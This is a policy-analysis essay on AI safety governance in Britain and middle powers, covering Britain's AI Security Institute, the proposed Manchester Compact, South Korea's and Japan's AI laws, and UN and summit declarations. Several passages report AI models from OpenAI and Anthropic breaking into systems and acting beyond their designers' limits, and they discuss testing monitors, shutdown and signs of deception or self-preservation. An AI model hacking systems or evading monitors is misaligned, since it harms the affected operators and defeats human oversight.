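Britain has less leverage than the EU because its market is smaller, with about 69 million people against the EU's 450 million. If a developer makes €2 billion a year in profit from the EU and the same profit per person in Britain, it makes about €300 million a year in Britain. A rule that cost it €400 million a year in either market would drive it out of Britain but not out of the EU.

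That doesn't rule out a binding law. If Britain copied the EU's duties, complying would cost developers almost nothing extra, since they already do the work for the EU. Britain's relationship with the United States is a better reason to expect voluntary rules. Britain relies on American models, cloud services and investment, and its intelligence agency GCHQ has worked closely with the US National Security Agency for decades. Regulating American companies against the US government's wishes would put some of this at risk, though there is no public sign that the US has threatened intelligence ties over AI rules. Voluntary testing avoids that risk, so the interest explanation predicts that Britain will prefer it.

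### From safety to security

Rishi Sunak's government set up a Frontier AI Taskforce in April 2023 with £100 million and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. The American institute, founded three months later, got $10 million (about a twelfth as much), according to OMFIF's *National approaches to AI safety diverge in focus*. By mid-2024 the two countries had agreed to develop safety tests together. British policy relied on voluntary commitments, and a civil servant told an OMFIF seminar that existing regulators could handle the new risks within their own remits.

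Labour won the July 2024 election and promised a firmer approach to AI. The King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for Parliament, said ministers would seek "appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, as Deniston, Edwards and Bond noted in *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*.

In February 2025, three days after the Paris summit where it had declined to sign the declaration, the government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs (Rough, 2026), reports that the government had earlier defined AI safety as preventing and mitigating harm from AI "whether accidental or deliberate". The word "security" emphasises deliberate harm, and ministers said the institute would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The institute kept working on alignment, although a strict reading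 of its new name would have ended that work, because a misaligned model can do harm that nobody intended. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research.

The new name suited the US government, which dropped "safety" from its own institute's name four months later. In the month of the British renaming, the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the promised law to align with the Trump administration. If that is right, Britain's relationship with the US directly affected what it was willing to make binding.

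In September 2025 Britain and the United States signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a non-binding memorandum on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. American companies announced large investments in Britain alongside it, and the two countries' testing institutes agreed to work together on measurement and standards. Although Britain had kept its AI policy friendly to American companies, the United States suspended the deal that December because of trade disputes unrelated to that policy, including one over British food rules.

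### What became of the promised law

The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no AI bill. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) called the omission conspicuous and pointed to a different bill that would let businesses test AI products under controlled conditions. Andy Burnham, who replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister that summer, hasn't revived the promise of an AI bill. He told MPs on 30 November that international principles should come before further national legislation, and the government has no timetable for one, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Ten days earlier, the government had answered a parliamentary committee's call for comprehensive AI legislation by emphasising the role of existing regulators.

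AI minister Kanishka Narayan has argued that Britain has already, in effect, banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that could surpass or outmanoeuvre human control. *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026) reports his argument that Britain lacks the power supply and data centres to build it, and that copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model there. A lawyer told Breese that Narayan was overstating the position. A developer that copies unlicensed work risks a lawsuit from the owners, which is different from a ban. British copyright law also doesn't stop a company from training a model abroad, for example in Texas.

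*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham in September to back a ban on superintelligence, and that the government said this wasn't the right approach. The refusal would be puzzling if Britain could never build superintelligence, because a ban then wouldn't restrict its developers. Ministers may fear a quarrel with American companies, or they may hope that Britain will have a frontier developer one day. Breese writes that Narayan considers building frontier models in Britain a national priority.

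### What each side gets from voluntary testing

The institute's main benefit is that the government learns early what new models can do. If staff find before a model's release that it can break into a certain kind of network, the government has time to warn the operators of those networks. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way and with attracting top technical staff while paying less than the private sector. Other countries, including France and Japan, have set up similar organisations, often with British help.

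Developers get free testing from people who can draw on government knowledge of weapons and hacking, expertise a company would struggle to hire. They can then fix flaws before customers or criminals find them. They can also tell the public that a government has examined the model. Their cooperation makes it harder for MPs to argue that a law is urgent.

All of this depends on goodwill. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British arrangements. The missing measures include legal powers to get access to models and to stop a dangerous system, mandatory incident reporting, and controls on training and internal use. The institute can tell a developer that its model is unsafe, but it can't delay the release.

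Developers decide whether to share each new model with the institute. Sharing takes staff time and may produce an embarrassing finding. Refusing avoids both but makes legislation more likely, so developers have the most reason to share when ministers look ready to legislate. The threat of legislation has weakened since 2024. The institute also has a reason to soften its findings, because a developer it embarrasses can withhold its next model. There is no public evidence that it has done so, and its warnings in November 2026 were blunt.

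The American government could also cut off the institute's access. On its face, the June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models shut out all foreigners, including British government testers. A British law requiring access would not solve this problem, because a developer couldn't obey both that law and an American order forbidding access.

### New interests, new ministers or new danger

In 2026 Britain changed what it asked of other governments much more than what it demanded of companies at home. On 22 September Burnham told the UN General Assembly that he would put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency. He wanted a common set of global principles and standards that would secure transparency and access, according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026). In November his government signed the new Paris declaration and the San Francisco Declaration.

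| | What it restricts | Who bears the restriction | How binding | Who oversees it | Risks named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Institute's testing, since 2023** | Nothing by law; asks for early access | Mostly US developers, by consent | Voluntary | The institute | Misuse, loss of control |
| **Cyber Security and Resilience Bill** | Weak security in essential services and data centres | Operators in Britain | Law with penalties, once passed | British regulators | Cyberattacks |
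| **G20 plan** | Developing frontier models without openness and outside checks | Frontier developers | Undecided; probably a declaration | Independent experts | Misuse, loss of control |

One explanation for the change is that British interests shifted. Britain still had the same market and no frontier developer of its own, but the suspended technology deal left it with less to lose by annoying Washington, and the June directive showed how fast it could lose American models. Britain's turn in the rotating G20 presidency also made a global agreement more valuable to its government as host. The timing fits this explanation only partly, because the deal had already been on hold for five months when Starmer's government left an AI bill out of the King's Speech.

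The change of prime minister fits the September announcement better, since Burnham made it within about two months of taking office. But it does not fit the record on legislation, because Starmer and Burnham both put off a law on frontier models. Both also kept an institute founded by a Conservative.

The effect of perceived danger is easiest to test within Burnham's own premiership. At Labour's conference in September, he promised a global code that would capture AI's benefits while being "clear-eyed about its risks". By 30 November, he was telling MPs that it was time to draw a line in the sand. Britain's strategic position had hardly changed in those two months. But in October, former OpenAI and Anthropic employees had told MPs about the safety concerns that led them to leave. A cyberattack then hit the welfare ministry, and Burnham thought AI had probably assisted it. In November, the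 National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks than in the previous six months combined.

On 29 November the institute's directors wrote to Burnham that AI systems could advance "faster than the ability to oversee and control them". In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a transcript published by one of the MPs who questioned him, the prime minister attributes a "change in our posture" to advice from the institute and others, including the companies. That may not be his real reason, but the dates support it as an explanation for the change of tone. They don't support it as an explanation for the G20 plan, which came two months before the letter. AI agents had hacked government bodies over the summer, and those incidents could have prompted the plan. Burnham, as a new prime minister, could also have been looking for a cause.

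Fear, and perhaps the new prime minister, probably explain when Britain moved. Strategic position better explains why it moved towards tests and talks rather than a statute. Burnham's caution at home is only moderate evidence for this, because four months is a short time to write a complicated law.

Several documents could settle more of this:

- The institute's advice to Starmer in early 2026. If it was as alarming as the November letter, the change of prime minister mattered. If it was much milder, the danger probably did.
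- The first planning papers for the G20 presidency. If AI was already the main theme before Burnham took office, he can't have been the cause.
- The advice to ministers on dropping the AI bill from the May 2026 speech, and any messages from Washington about it.

The National Archives normally receives cabinet papers after 20 years, so MPs' inquiries are a more promising source of evidence. If the American technology deal were revived and Britain softened its demands soon afterwards while incidents continued, that would suggest interests mattered more than fear.

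### The Manchester Compact

Burnham wants G20 leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when they meet there on 27 and 28 November 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. And AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The institute will publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026, and Britain is offering other countries its expertise.

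The first guardrail calls for alignment, which nobody can yet guarantee. According to the institute's letter, quoted in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026), there is no known method for making a model consistently act as its developers intend. Taken literally, the guardrail would exclude every frontier model. A usable standard would have to focus on the guardrail's second half, for example by testing whether monitors catch a misbehaving model and whether staff can shut it down.

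The G20 works by consensus, so either the United States or China could block a text. A White House official said that Washington would press members not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). Kratsios repeated the objection at the UN Security Council a day after Burnham's speech (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). The four guardrails don't require a new body, which leaves some room for a deal, and Burnham credited the word "guardrails" to President Trump. But Burnham also suggested placing the independent experts inside AI companies, which American and Chinese developers would both have reason to resist. China also has reason to dislike the fourth guardrail, because keeping models from bad actors is hard to reconcile with releasing them for anyone to download.

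*Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham has presented Britain as an honest broker. The institute gives Britain technical credibility, and its contacts extend to China as well as the United States. But Britain has just signed an American-led declaration that Chinese state media condemned, which makes neutrality harder to claim. In Krasner's terms, Britain can set the agenda and write the first draft, but it has no advanced chips to offer and no market large enough to use as a threat.

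The timetable is also slow. At the 2026 pace of about 2 points a month on Epoch AI's index, the best models will gain about 24 points before the summit, more than the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Burnham has acknowledged that governments may have to start introducing safeguards earlier. In *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, Barker (2026) thinks the timeline could shift dramatically.

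Britain could fall back on a smaller group, which Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report, calls a "coalition of the willing". Without the United States, such a coalition could agree more easily on strict standards, but it would have few frontier developers to apply them to unless the companies joined on their own.

Burnham has put international principles before legislation, so any British law must wait for a summit at which Washington has a veto. He could instead legislate first, with a short statute requiring developers to let the institute test any frontier model they sell in Britain. This would be a small burden on developers, since some already allow such testing, and it would apply even if the summit failed.

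## Middle powers: depending on other countries' models

Britain can at least examine some frontier models before their release. Most countries first see a model when it goes on sale, and they can lose access suddenly, as Anthropic's foreign customers did in June 2026. The interest explanation predicted that middle powers would want binding rules for American and Chinese developers, light rules at home and continued access. That prediction treats all dependent countries alike, but a country that makes memory chips has more to bargain with than one that only buys AI services, and different things to lose.

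### Four kinds of middle power

South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands supply chips or the machines that make them. They lose Chinese customers when transfers are controlled, but all three rely on the United States for their defence. They are therefore likely to accept American-led controls in principle and ask for exemptions for their own companies. The Netherlands is included here only as the home of ASML, because its AI law is the EU's.

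The Gulf states have capital and cheap energy for data centres, but they need American chips. They therefore have good reason to promise that the chips won't end up in China. They also hope to attract AI developers, so they have little reason to regulate them.

India and Brazil have large markets, so they can set rules for services sold to their public. They also want cheap models from any source, which gives them a reason to oppose limits on transfers and open release.

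Canada, Singapore and Switzerland have strong researchers or a tradition of hosting negotiations. They can use these strengths to develop testing methods and host meetings, neither of which costs much.

| | Predicted commitments | What would count against the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| **Chip and equipment suppliers** | Support for transfer controls, with exemptions; duties for frontier developers that spare their own | Giving up sales to China without compensation |
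| **Gulf states** | Promises to guard chips and models; few duties on developers | A binding limit on training in Gulf data centres |
| **Large markets** | Binding rules on local services; demands for access and a larger say | A ban on cheap foreign models for safety reasons |
| **Diplomatic and research centres** | Voluntary tests, shared methods, meetings | Costly duties on foreign developers, ahead of larger markets |

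### The rules in twenty jurisdictions

The most detailed evidence comes from *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, which Josephine Schwab and four colleagues published in August 2026. They looked for jurisdictions where, by outside estimates, no locally based developer had trained a model with 10²⁶ or more operations. France and Canada qualified because Mistral AI and Cohere fell below that threshold. The team also wanted a range of regions, and languages it could read. It then scored each candidate on factors such as economic weight, defence and computing resources to check that the sample was varied. Kenya scored lowest and France highest.

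The researchers read laws, guidance, strategies and bills, and recorded each section that dealt with one of four tasks:

- assessing risks large enough to disrupt a sector or cause serious harm
- evaluating models, or checking claims about them
- prohibiting uses or capabilities, and watching for breaches
- reporting serious incidents

The dataset contains 382 provisions from 101 documents, plus 205 confirmed absences, where a completed search found nothing. For each section, it lists who had to act and whether the text was binding.

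Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22 percent, were binding. The EU had 26 of these and the United Kingdom 12, while France and Germany had none beyond EU law. The other 16 jurisdictions had the remaining 47, including 18 in Brazil and eight in South Korea, but seven of the 16 had none.

Very few binding provisions applied to the companies that build models. Outside the EU, only South Korea had an economy-wide law in force that required developers to assess systemic risks, and no country legally required them to report serious incidents. Of the 127 prohibitions, 90 banned a use of AI and only 24 banned a capability. More than half of the prohibitions didn't specify how anyone would detect a breach.

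These results count against the original prediction about middle powers, because most of these countries' binding rules apply to local courts, platforms and other organisations already under supervision. It is plausible that middle powers want to bind foreign developers but lack the leverage, though adding leverage to the theory after seeing the results makes the theory harder to refute. Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have drafted bills with strict duties for developers, but none had passed by July 2026. Drafting a bill commits a government to very little, so these bills are weak evidence of what the four governments would accept.

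The narrower predictions fit the evidence better. Only two of the United Arab Emirates' 32 provisions were binding, both in the data protection rules of a Dubai financial free zone. The UAE also signed the San Francisco Declaration, as did Qatar. Brazil's binding rules covered courts, elections and crimes, and India's only binding instrument covered online intermediaries such as social media platforms. Canada was expanding its testing institute without giving it any power over developers. Singapore had published detailed tests for attacks on models, and its government promised to test frontier models itself. Switzerland had only one relevant instrument, and an expert who reviewed the Swiss findings attributed this to reliance on the EU's AI Act.

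Market size doesn't fully explain which partners countries choose. Brazil and India are in the same group, but Brazil joined China's WAICO while India signed the American-led San Francisco Declaration.

The rules that most directly address alignment are also among the least binding on developers. Emirati ethics documents contain most of the prohibitions related to loss of control, including one on systems that autonomously hurt or deceive people. The Australian state of New South Wales requires its agencies to follow a framework that includes checking whether a system resists shutdown or shows signs of deception or self-preservation, but the framework doesn't bind the model's developer.

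Schwab and colleagues chose their sample deliberately, so the percentages don't describe middle powers in general. They built their categories partly from the EU's AI Act, which helps make the EU look thorough. A count of sections also measures how much a government has written rather than how much it demands. They excluded defence and national security, where Gulf promises about chips would probably appear.

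The coding also has some problems. Anthropic's Claude helped extract 471 of the 587 records, and although researchers checked every one, the team had no fluent readers of Arabic, German, Hebrew or Korean. The abstract states that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models, but the main text includes an article of South Korean law that does. The text also reports no evaluation rules in Taiwan, although the summary table lists some. Neither mistake changes the overall picture, but small differences between countries shouldn't carry much weight.

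### South Korea's duties and Japan's requests

South Korea and Japan are American allies with important chip industries and smaller AI developers, and both need foreign models. If strategic position determines the content of safety commitments, their AI laws should be similar.

Japan's parliament approved the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, the government wants Japan to be the world's "most AI-friendly country". The Act's only direct duty on companies is to "endeavor to cooperate" with government measures. The law firm White & Case, in *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law*, also found that the Act gives developers and business users duties but states no penalty. Officials can investigate infringements of people's rights and give advice, and Japanese media expect that they will also be able to name offenders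 publicly.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and imposes binding duties. It covers generative AI, "high-impact" systems in fields such as healthcare and energy, and the most powerful systems, which it calls "high-performance". Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that a system can fall into both of the last two categories, in which case its developer faces both sets of duties.

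| | South Korea's AI Basic Act | Japan's AI Promotion Act |
|---|---|---|
| **What it restricts** | Running high-impact, generative or very large systems without safeguards | Nothing directly |
| **Who bears the restriction** | Developers and companies that use AI in their services, including foreign ones | Companies, by cooperation |
| **How binding** | Law with small fines | Law without penalties |
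| **Who oversees it** | Science ministry | AI headquarters in the cabinet |
| **Risks named** | Harm to life, safety and basic rights | Misuse and infringement of rights |

Article 32 deals with high-performance systems. ZDNet Korea's *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로* (2026) lists three conditions, all of which a system must meet:

- its training used at least 10²⁶ operations
- it uses the most advanced AI technology
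- it could have a broad and serious effect on life, physical safety or basic rights

Its developer must then find, assess and reduce risks throughout development and operation, set up a way to monitor and respond to incidents, and send the results to the science minister.

A model trained on 15 trillion tokens reaches 10²⁶ operations at about 1.1 trillion parameters. That is ten times the training compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would face the EU's strictest duties for models but would not fall under Article 32.

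Schwab and colleagues chose their sample using the same threshold as South Korea. By their estimates, no South Korean developer had crossed it by July 2026, so in practice Article 32 applied only to foreign companies. The interest explanation predicts this for a country with its own developers to protect. But South Korea may also have had other reasons for choosing the threshold, since California uses the same figure to define a frontier model and a high threshold focuses regulation on the most dangerous systems.

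The US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for exporters, advises American companies to assess compliance before they launch a product in South Korea. But the law's penalties are unlikely to worry a large developer. FPF puts the maximum fine at 30 million won, or about $21,000, while the EU's ceiling for providers of general-purpose models is at least €15 million. *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law* (Yoo, 2026) reports that South Korea also promised a grace period of at least a year for investigations and fines, so it could not fine anyone before late January 2027.

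South Korean officials described their country's safety duties for frontier AI as a world first (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). This claim is doubtful, because the EU's duties for models with systemic risk had applied since August 2025, though the Commission could not yet enforce them.

In practice, the two countries differ less than their laws do. Transformer's *Japan's unusual approach to AI policy* reports that Japanese companies often follow government instructions that aren't legally binding. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". Such guidance probably works better on a Japanese bank, which needs its regulator's goodwill every year, than on an American developer with few staff in Tokyo, even though Japan has more reason to protect its own companies.

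Both governments avoided imposing large costs on their own developers, as the interest explanation predicts. But interest doesn't explain why one wrote enforceable duties and the other a request. Japan's administrative habits and its anxiety about falling behind in the use of AI explain the difference better. Transformer cites a government survey in which 23.7 percent of Japanese companies planned to use AI proactively, compared with 39.2 percent in the United States and 48.5 percent in China. A government trying to persuade hesitant companies to adopt AI has a reason to avoid penalties, whatever its position in the chip trade.

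South Korea may soon provide a better test of the interest explanation. If it raises its threshold just as a South Korean developer is about to cross it, that would be strong evidence for the explanation. Members of its parliament proposed nine amendments to the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). One would let the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety, and another would make companies set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do. In November, the government said it would rely first on the Basic Act and existing laws, and legislate separately for gaps such as defence, according to *AI 입법 중복 막는다* (Seoul Shinmun, 2026).

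### Gaining influence between two rivals

So far, middle powers have appeared mostly as accepting or resisting rules made by others. Tran (2026) argues in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that some of them can shape those rules because nobody fully understands how large models work.

Tran argues that even developers have difficulty explaining a model's output, and that commercial secrecy and military rivalry make it harder still for outsiders to check a model. Governments therefore rely instead on audits, certificates and required disclosures, which give influence to whoever runs them. If the United States and China can't verify each other's claims, a third country that both trust could do some of the checking. Tran calls the countries best placed to do this "technological swing states" and describes three ways they gain influence.

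South Korea delays choosing between China and the United States. It sells more than half of its semiconductor exports to China but depends on the United States for security, so committing fully to either would put its exports or its security at risk. American controls on chipmaking equipment in 2022 and 2023 threatened the Chinese factories of Samsung and SK Hynix. South Korea obtained waivers that let both companies keep supplying those factories with American equipment without a separate licence each time. Tran compares the waivers to financial options, because they let South Korea postpone any irreversible decision.

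The waivers show that delay can protect a country's trade, but they are weak evidence of influence over the rules, because the controls stayed in place and Washington could cancel the waivers. By mid-2025 the Trump administration was signalling that it might. The episode fits the prediction that chip suppliers will accept controls and seek exemptions.

Singapore aligns selectively, working with different partners on different tasks. Its strengths are in data centres, cybersecurity and testing methods, which it can adapt to a new partner more easily than South Korea can move a chip factory. The San Francisco Declaration is a useful test of this account because Singapore signed it and Chinese state media condemned it. Signing is consistent with selective alignment if Singapore has made a similar commitment with China. Tran writes that Singapore cooperates with China, the United States and the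 EU, but names no specific Chinese agreement. Without such an agreement, the signature looks more like ordinary alignment with Washington.

India mediates by changing what the negotiations are about. Tran's main example is the 2023 G20 summit in New Delhi, where India used its presidency to move the discussion of AI from precaution and security towards development and inclusion. Later negotiations adopted similar language. But China's initiative of October 2023 also demanded equal weight for development, and many poorer countries had wanted this for years, so it is difficult to say how much of this shift was due to India. The new language also did not settle any dispute between Washington and Beijing. At India's AI summit in 2026, an American official rejected global governance of AI outright.

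No middle power in the three cases certified an American model for China or a Chinese model for the United States, so the most original part of the theory remains untested. Tran presents the network concepts as ways of thinking about a country's position, doesn't claim that the three governments planned these strategies, and leaves Canada, Brazil and the Emirates for later work.

### Could middle powers act together?

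Larouche's advice that the EU should ally with other middle powers depends on the size of their combined market. If a developer again makes €2 billion a year in profit from the EU and as much per person elsewhere, it makes about €120 million in Australia, and about €1.1 billion in Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea together. If a safety rule cost the developer €600 million a year, it would leave any one of these four countries that imposed the rule alone, but would stay if all four imposed it together. India would add less than its population suggests, because a developer earns less from each customer there.

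A coalition could also use public purchasing, which needs no new legislation. Japan's 2026 guideline on buying generative AI already requires testing before use and another check after a major update. If ten governments asked every supplier for the same evidence that staff could stop its models, a developer would need to produce it only once and would lose ten contracts if it refused.

Australia has gone further than any of these partners. On 10 November 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory safeguards for AI companies operating there (The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026)). Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that frontier developers would have to allow independent evaluation, keep models secure throughout development and deployment, and notify the government quickly of incidents. A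 new regulator could impose significant penalties. The plan followed OpenAI's disclosure that one of its models had broken into a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. A review of the breach recommended that the government consider making companies report misaligned behaviour as well as cyberattacks, and Albanese accepted all of its recommendations.

Australia hasn't yet decided which companies the law would cover or when it would start. Five days after the announcement, it signed the San Francisco Declaration, so its government evidently sees no conflict between regulating American developers and working with Washington. If the law passes with its penalties intact, it will be hard to argue that a country needs its own frontier developer or a market the size of Europe's to impose duties on AI developers. But we still won't know whether Australia could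 keep those duties if the United States objected.

The policy analyst Anton Leicht is much more pessimistic, as Schwab and colleagues describe his work. He argues that the EU, which has the strongest law and the largest market of these governments, has repeatedly delayed its own rules and will find it politically hard to enforce them against frontier developers. The United States treats control over its AI development as a strategic necessity, so it won't accept limits written abroad. Middle powers suffer the disruption from AI and earn little from it. Leicht concludes that they should concentrate on how people and companies use AI.

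Most middle powers already regulate how AI is used, as the mapping showed. This is sensible for fraud or fake videos, where a local regulator can act against a local offender, but less useful against misalignment. A bank supervisor can require a bank to test its AI customer service agent, but neither the supervisor nor the bank can retrain the underlying model or see how it behaves inside the developer's data centre before release.

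Leicht's point about leverage is more serious, because the United States can bargain with coalition members one at a time. It can offer chips to the Emirates, investment to Japan and early access to new models to Singapore. The members also want different things from a coalition and don't agree on which models to regulate. A coalition could threaten to withhold ASML's machines or memory chips, over 60 percent of which are made in South Korea. But South Korea or the Netherlands would bear most of the harm, while Canada or Brazil would share the benefit.

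A more modest coalition would pool what its members learn from testing. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. If a Canadian or Japanese institute discovered that a model evaded its monitors, it could send the evidence to the AI Office. The other members would gain some enforcement power without passing a law that Washington could punish them for. In return, they would have to let the EU, which has the most staff and the only legal powers, decide which findings mattered.

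## Who signed which declaration

Shared declarations are easier to compare across countries than laws, because each government writes its own laws but all are offered the same declaration to sign. Seven declarations signed between November 2023 and November 2026 deal with AI in general or with frontier models. None is legally binding. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) finds that governments make the final decisions on such texts even when companies and campaign groups help to negotiate them.

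### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, including the United States, China and the United Kingdom. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from deliberate misuse and from problems of control and alignment. They made much milder promises, resolving to identify shared risks and build policies in response. They also agreed that frontier developers had a particularly strong responsibility for safety, but left the developers to decide how to meet it.

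At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a leaders' declaration, which mainly supported government safety institutes and cooperation between them. China wasn't part of the leaders' session. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a more specific statement. They agreed to work out thresholds, the points at which a model would pose severe risks unless its developer took precautions. Their examples included models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons and models that could escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves. China took part in the ministers' session but didn't sign the statement.

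The ministers wanted proposals for these thresholds in time for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but the Paris statement contained no thresholds. It was mostly about access to AI, jobs, energy use and avoiding market concentration. About 60 countries signed it, including China and India, and so did the EU.

The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the statement. If their public comments were sincere, they seem to have had opposite reasons. The US government gave no detailed explanation, but Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government complained that the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal properly with national security.

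A year later, both governments endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Press reports and Indian officials have given different totals for its endorsers. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries and two organisations, while Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a total of 91. Some of the difference is due to late endorsements, which the Indian government announced in NeGD's *More countries join the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*. The list attached to the official text of the AI Impact Summit (2026) has 87 countries, including the United States, China, Russia, Iran and Israel, as well as the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development.

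So many rivals could agree to the declaration because it requires so little. It names no dangerous capabilities and sets no duties for developers. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "risk" or "safety". On security, the endorsers recognise the importance of secure systems, "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that enable innovation. Elsewhere, they mostly "take note" of new platforms for sharing tools and research.

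### Resolutions at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly has adopted resolutions on civilian AI without a vote, so outsiders can learn little from them about which countries objected. It adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI this way in March 2024, and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build AI skills that July. In August 2025 it created a scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, also without a vote.

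The Assembly did vote on the panel's membership, approving the 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration that same month. The panel can only write reports, so it restricts American developers no more than the declaration does. But it is a standing UN body that the United States doesn't control, and the interest explanation predicted that the United States would prefer groups whose members it can choose.

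All 193 UN member states took part in the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026. The UN had collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. This fits the prediction that countries without frontier developers will care a great deal about unequal access. It also helps explain why texts open to every government tend to cover development.

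### A call for control and a hearing in New York

On 21 September 2026, after that summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, a group of leaders published the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which the Paris declaration of November cites as groundwork. The text and its signatories are in President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The leaders wanted three things:

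- mandatory testing before companies deploy a model, with independent evaluators who get enough access to judge the risks
- common standards and shared reporting of serious incidents
- work towards an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible and convene governments when a model crosses a capability threshold

Leaders of 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates, signed on the first day, as did the president of the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the number of countries had risen to 21 by the next day. The United States, China, the United Kingdom and France were not on the first list.

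The Call is the closest match so far to the interest explanation's prediction about middle powers. Its signatories asked for duties on frontier developers, nearly all of which are foreign to them, for an institution that UN members would create, and for oversight that doesn't widen the gap in access to AI. None of this would burden most of the signatories much, because they have no frontier developers to test. The Emirates' signature is a little surprising, since a country that hopes to attract developers had been expected to want few duties for them.

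Two days after the Call, the UN Security Council held a meeting on AI at France's request. In *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026), French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot said the break-ins were serious enough for the Council because the models had acted outside the limits their designers intended, even though both companies had promised better security. He also described Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models had hacked, as a Franco-American platform, so France had a company of its own to defend.

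Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Council that companies shouldn't build systems without strong evidence that those systems can be aligned, monitored and kept safe, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for common tests for misuse and loss of control, and for a system to notify governments of serious incidents. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, wanted a shared definition of an AI incident.

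The governments replied on the same day to the same warnings. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported these answers:

| | Answer |
|---|---|
| **United States** | Worries about control are no reason to pause development or constrain it with new global structures; allies should share in the benefits |
| **China** | Countries should be free to choose their technology, avoid exclusive groups and promote open-source models |
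| **United Kingdom** | The companies' warnings are right; the G20 should seek a single set of global standards |
| **France** | The international community must regulate AI, as it did atomic energy |

The American answer protects a lead, while the Chinese answer would help a country that is behind gain access and users. As ABC News reported them, neither answer addressed how to test for loss of control, which is what the companies had asked about. The two governments without a domestic developer at the very top were the most willing to accept common rules.

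Fear alone can't explain the split, because all four had heard the same testimony. Lobbying is also a poor explanation of the American answer, since the heads of two leading American companies had just asked for international standards. Differences in ideas could still explain the split, and a speech to the Security Council commits a country to even less than signing a declaration does.

China may have been more open to cooperating on safety than its ambassador's speech suggested. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted President Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with President Xi's position.

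### The Paris declaration of November 2026

The strongest promise in the Paris declaration is "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", with independent evaluation and oversight by national authorities. But each country's own authorities set or recognise those standards, so a government would have to enforce demanding standards only if it had them, and the promise would require nothing of a government with no standards.

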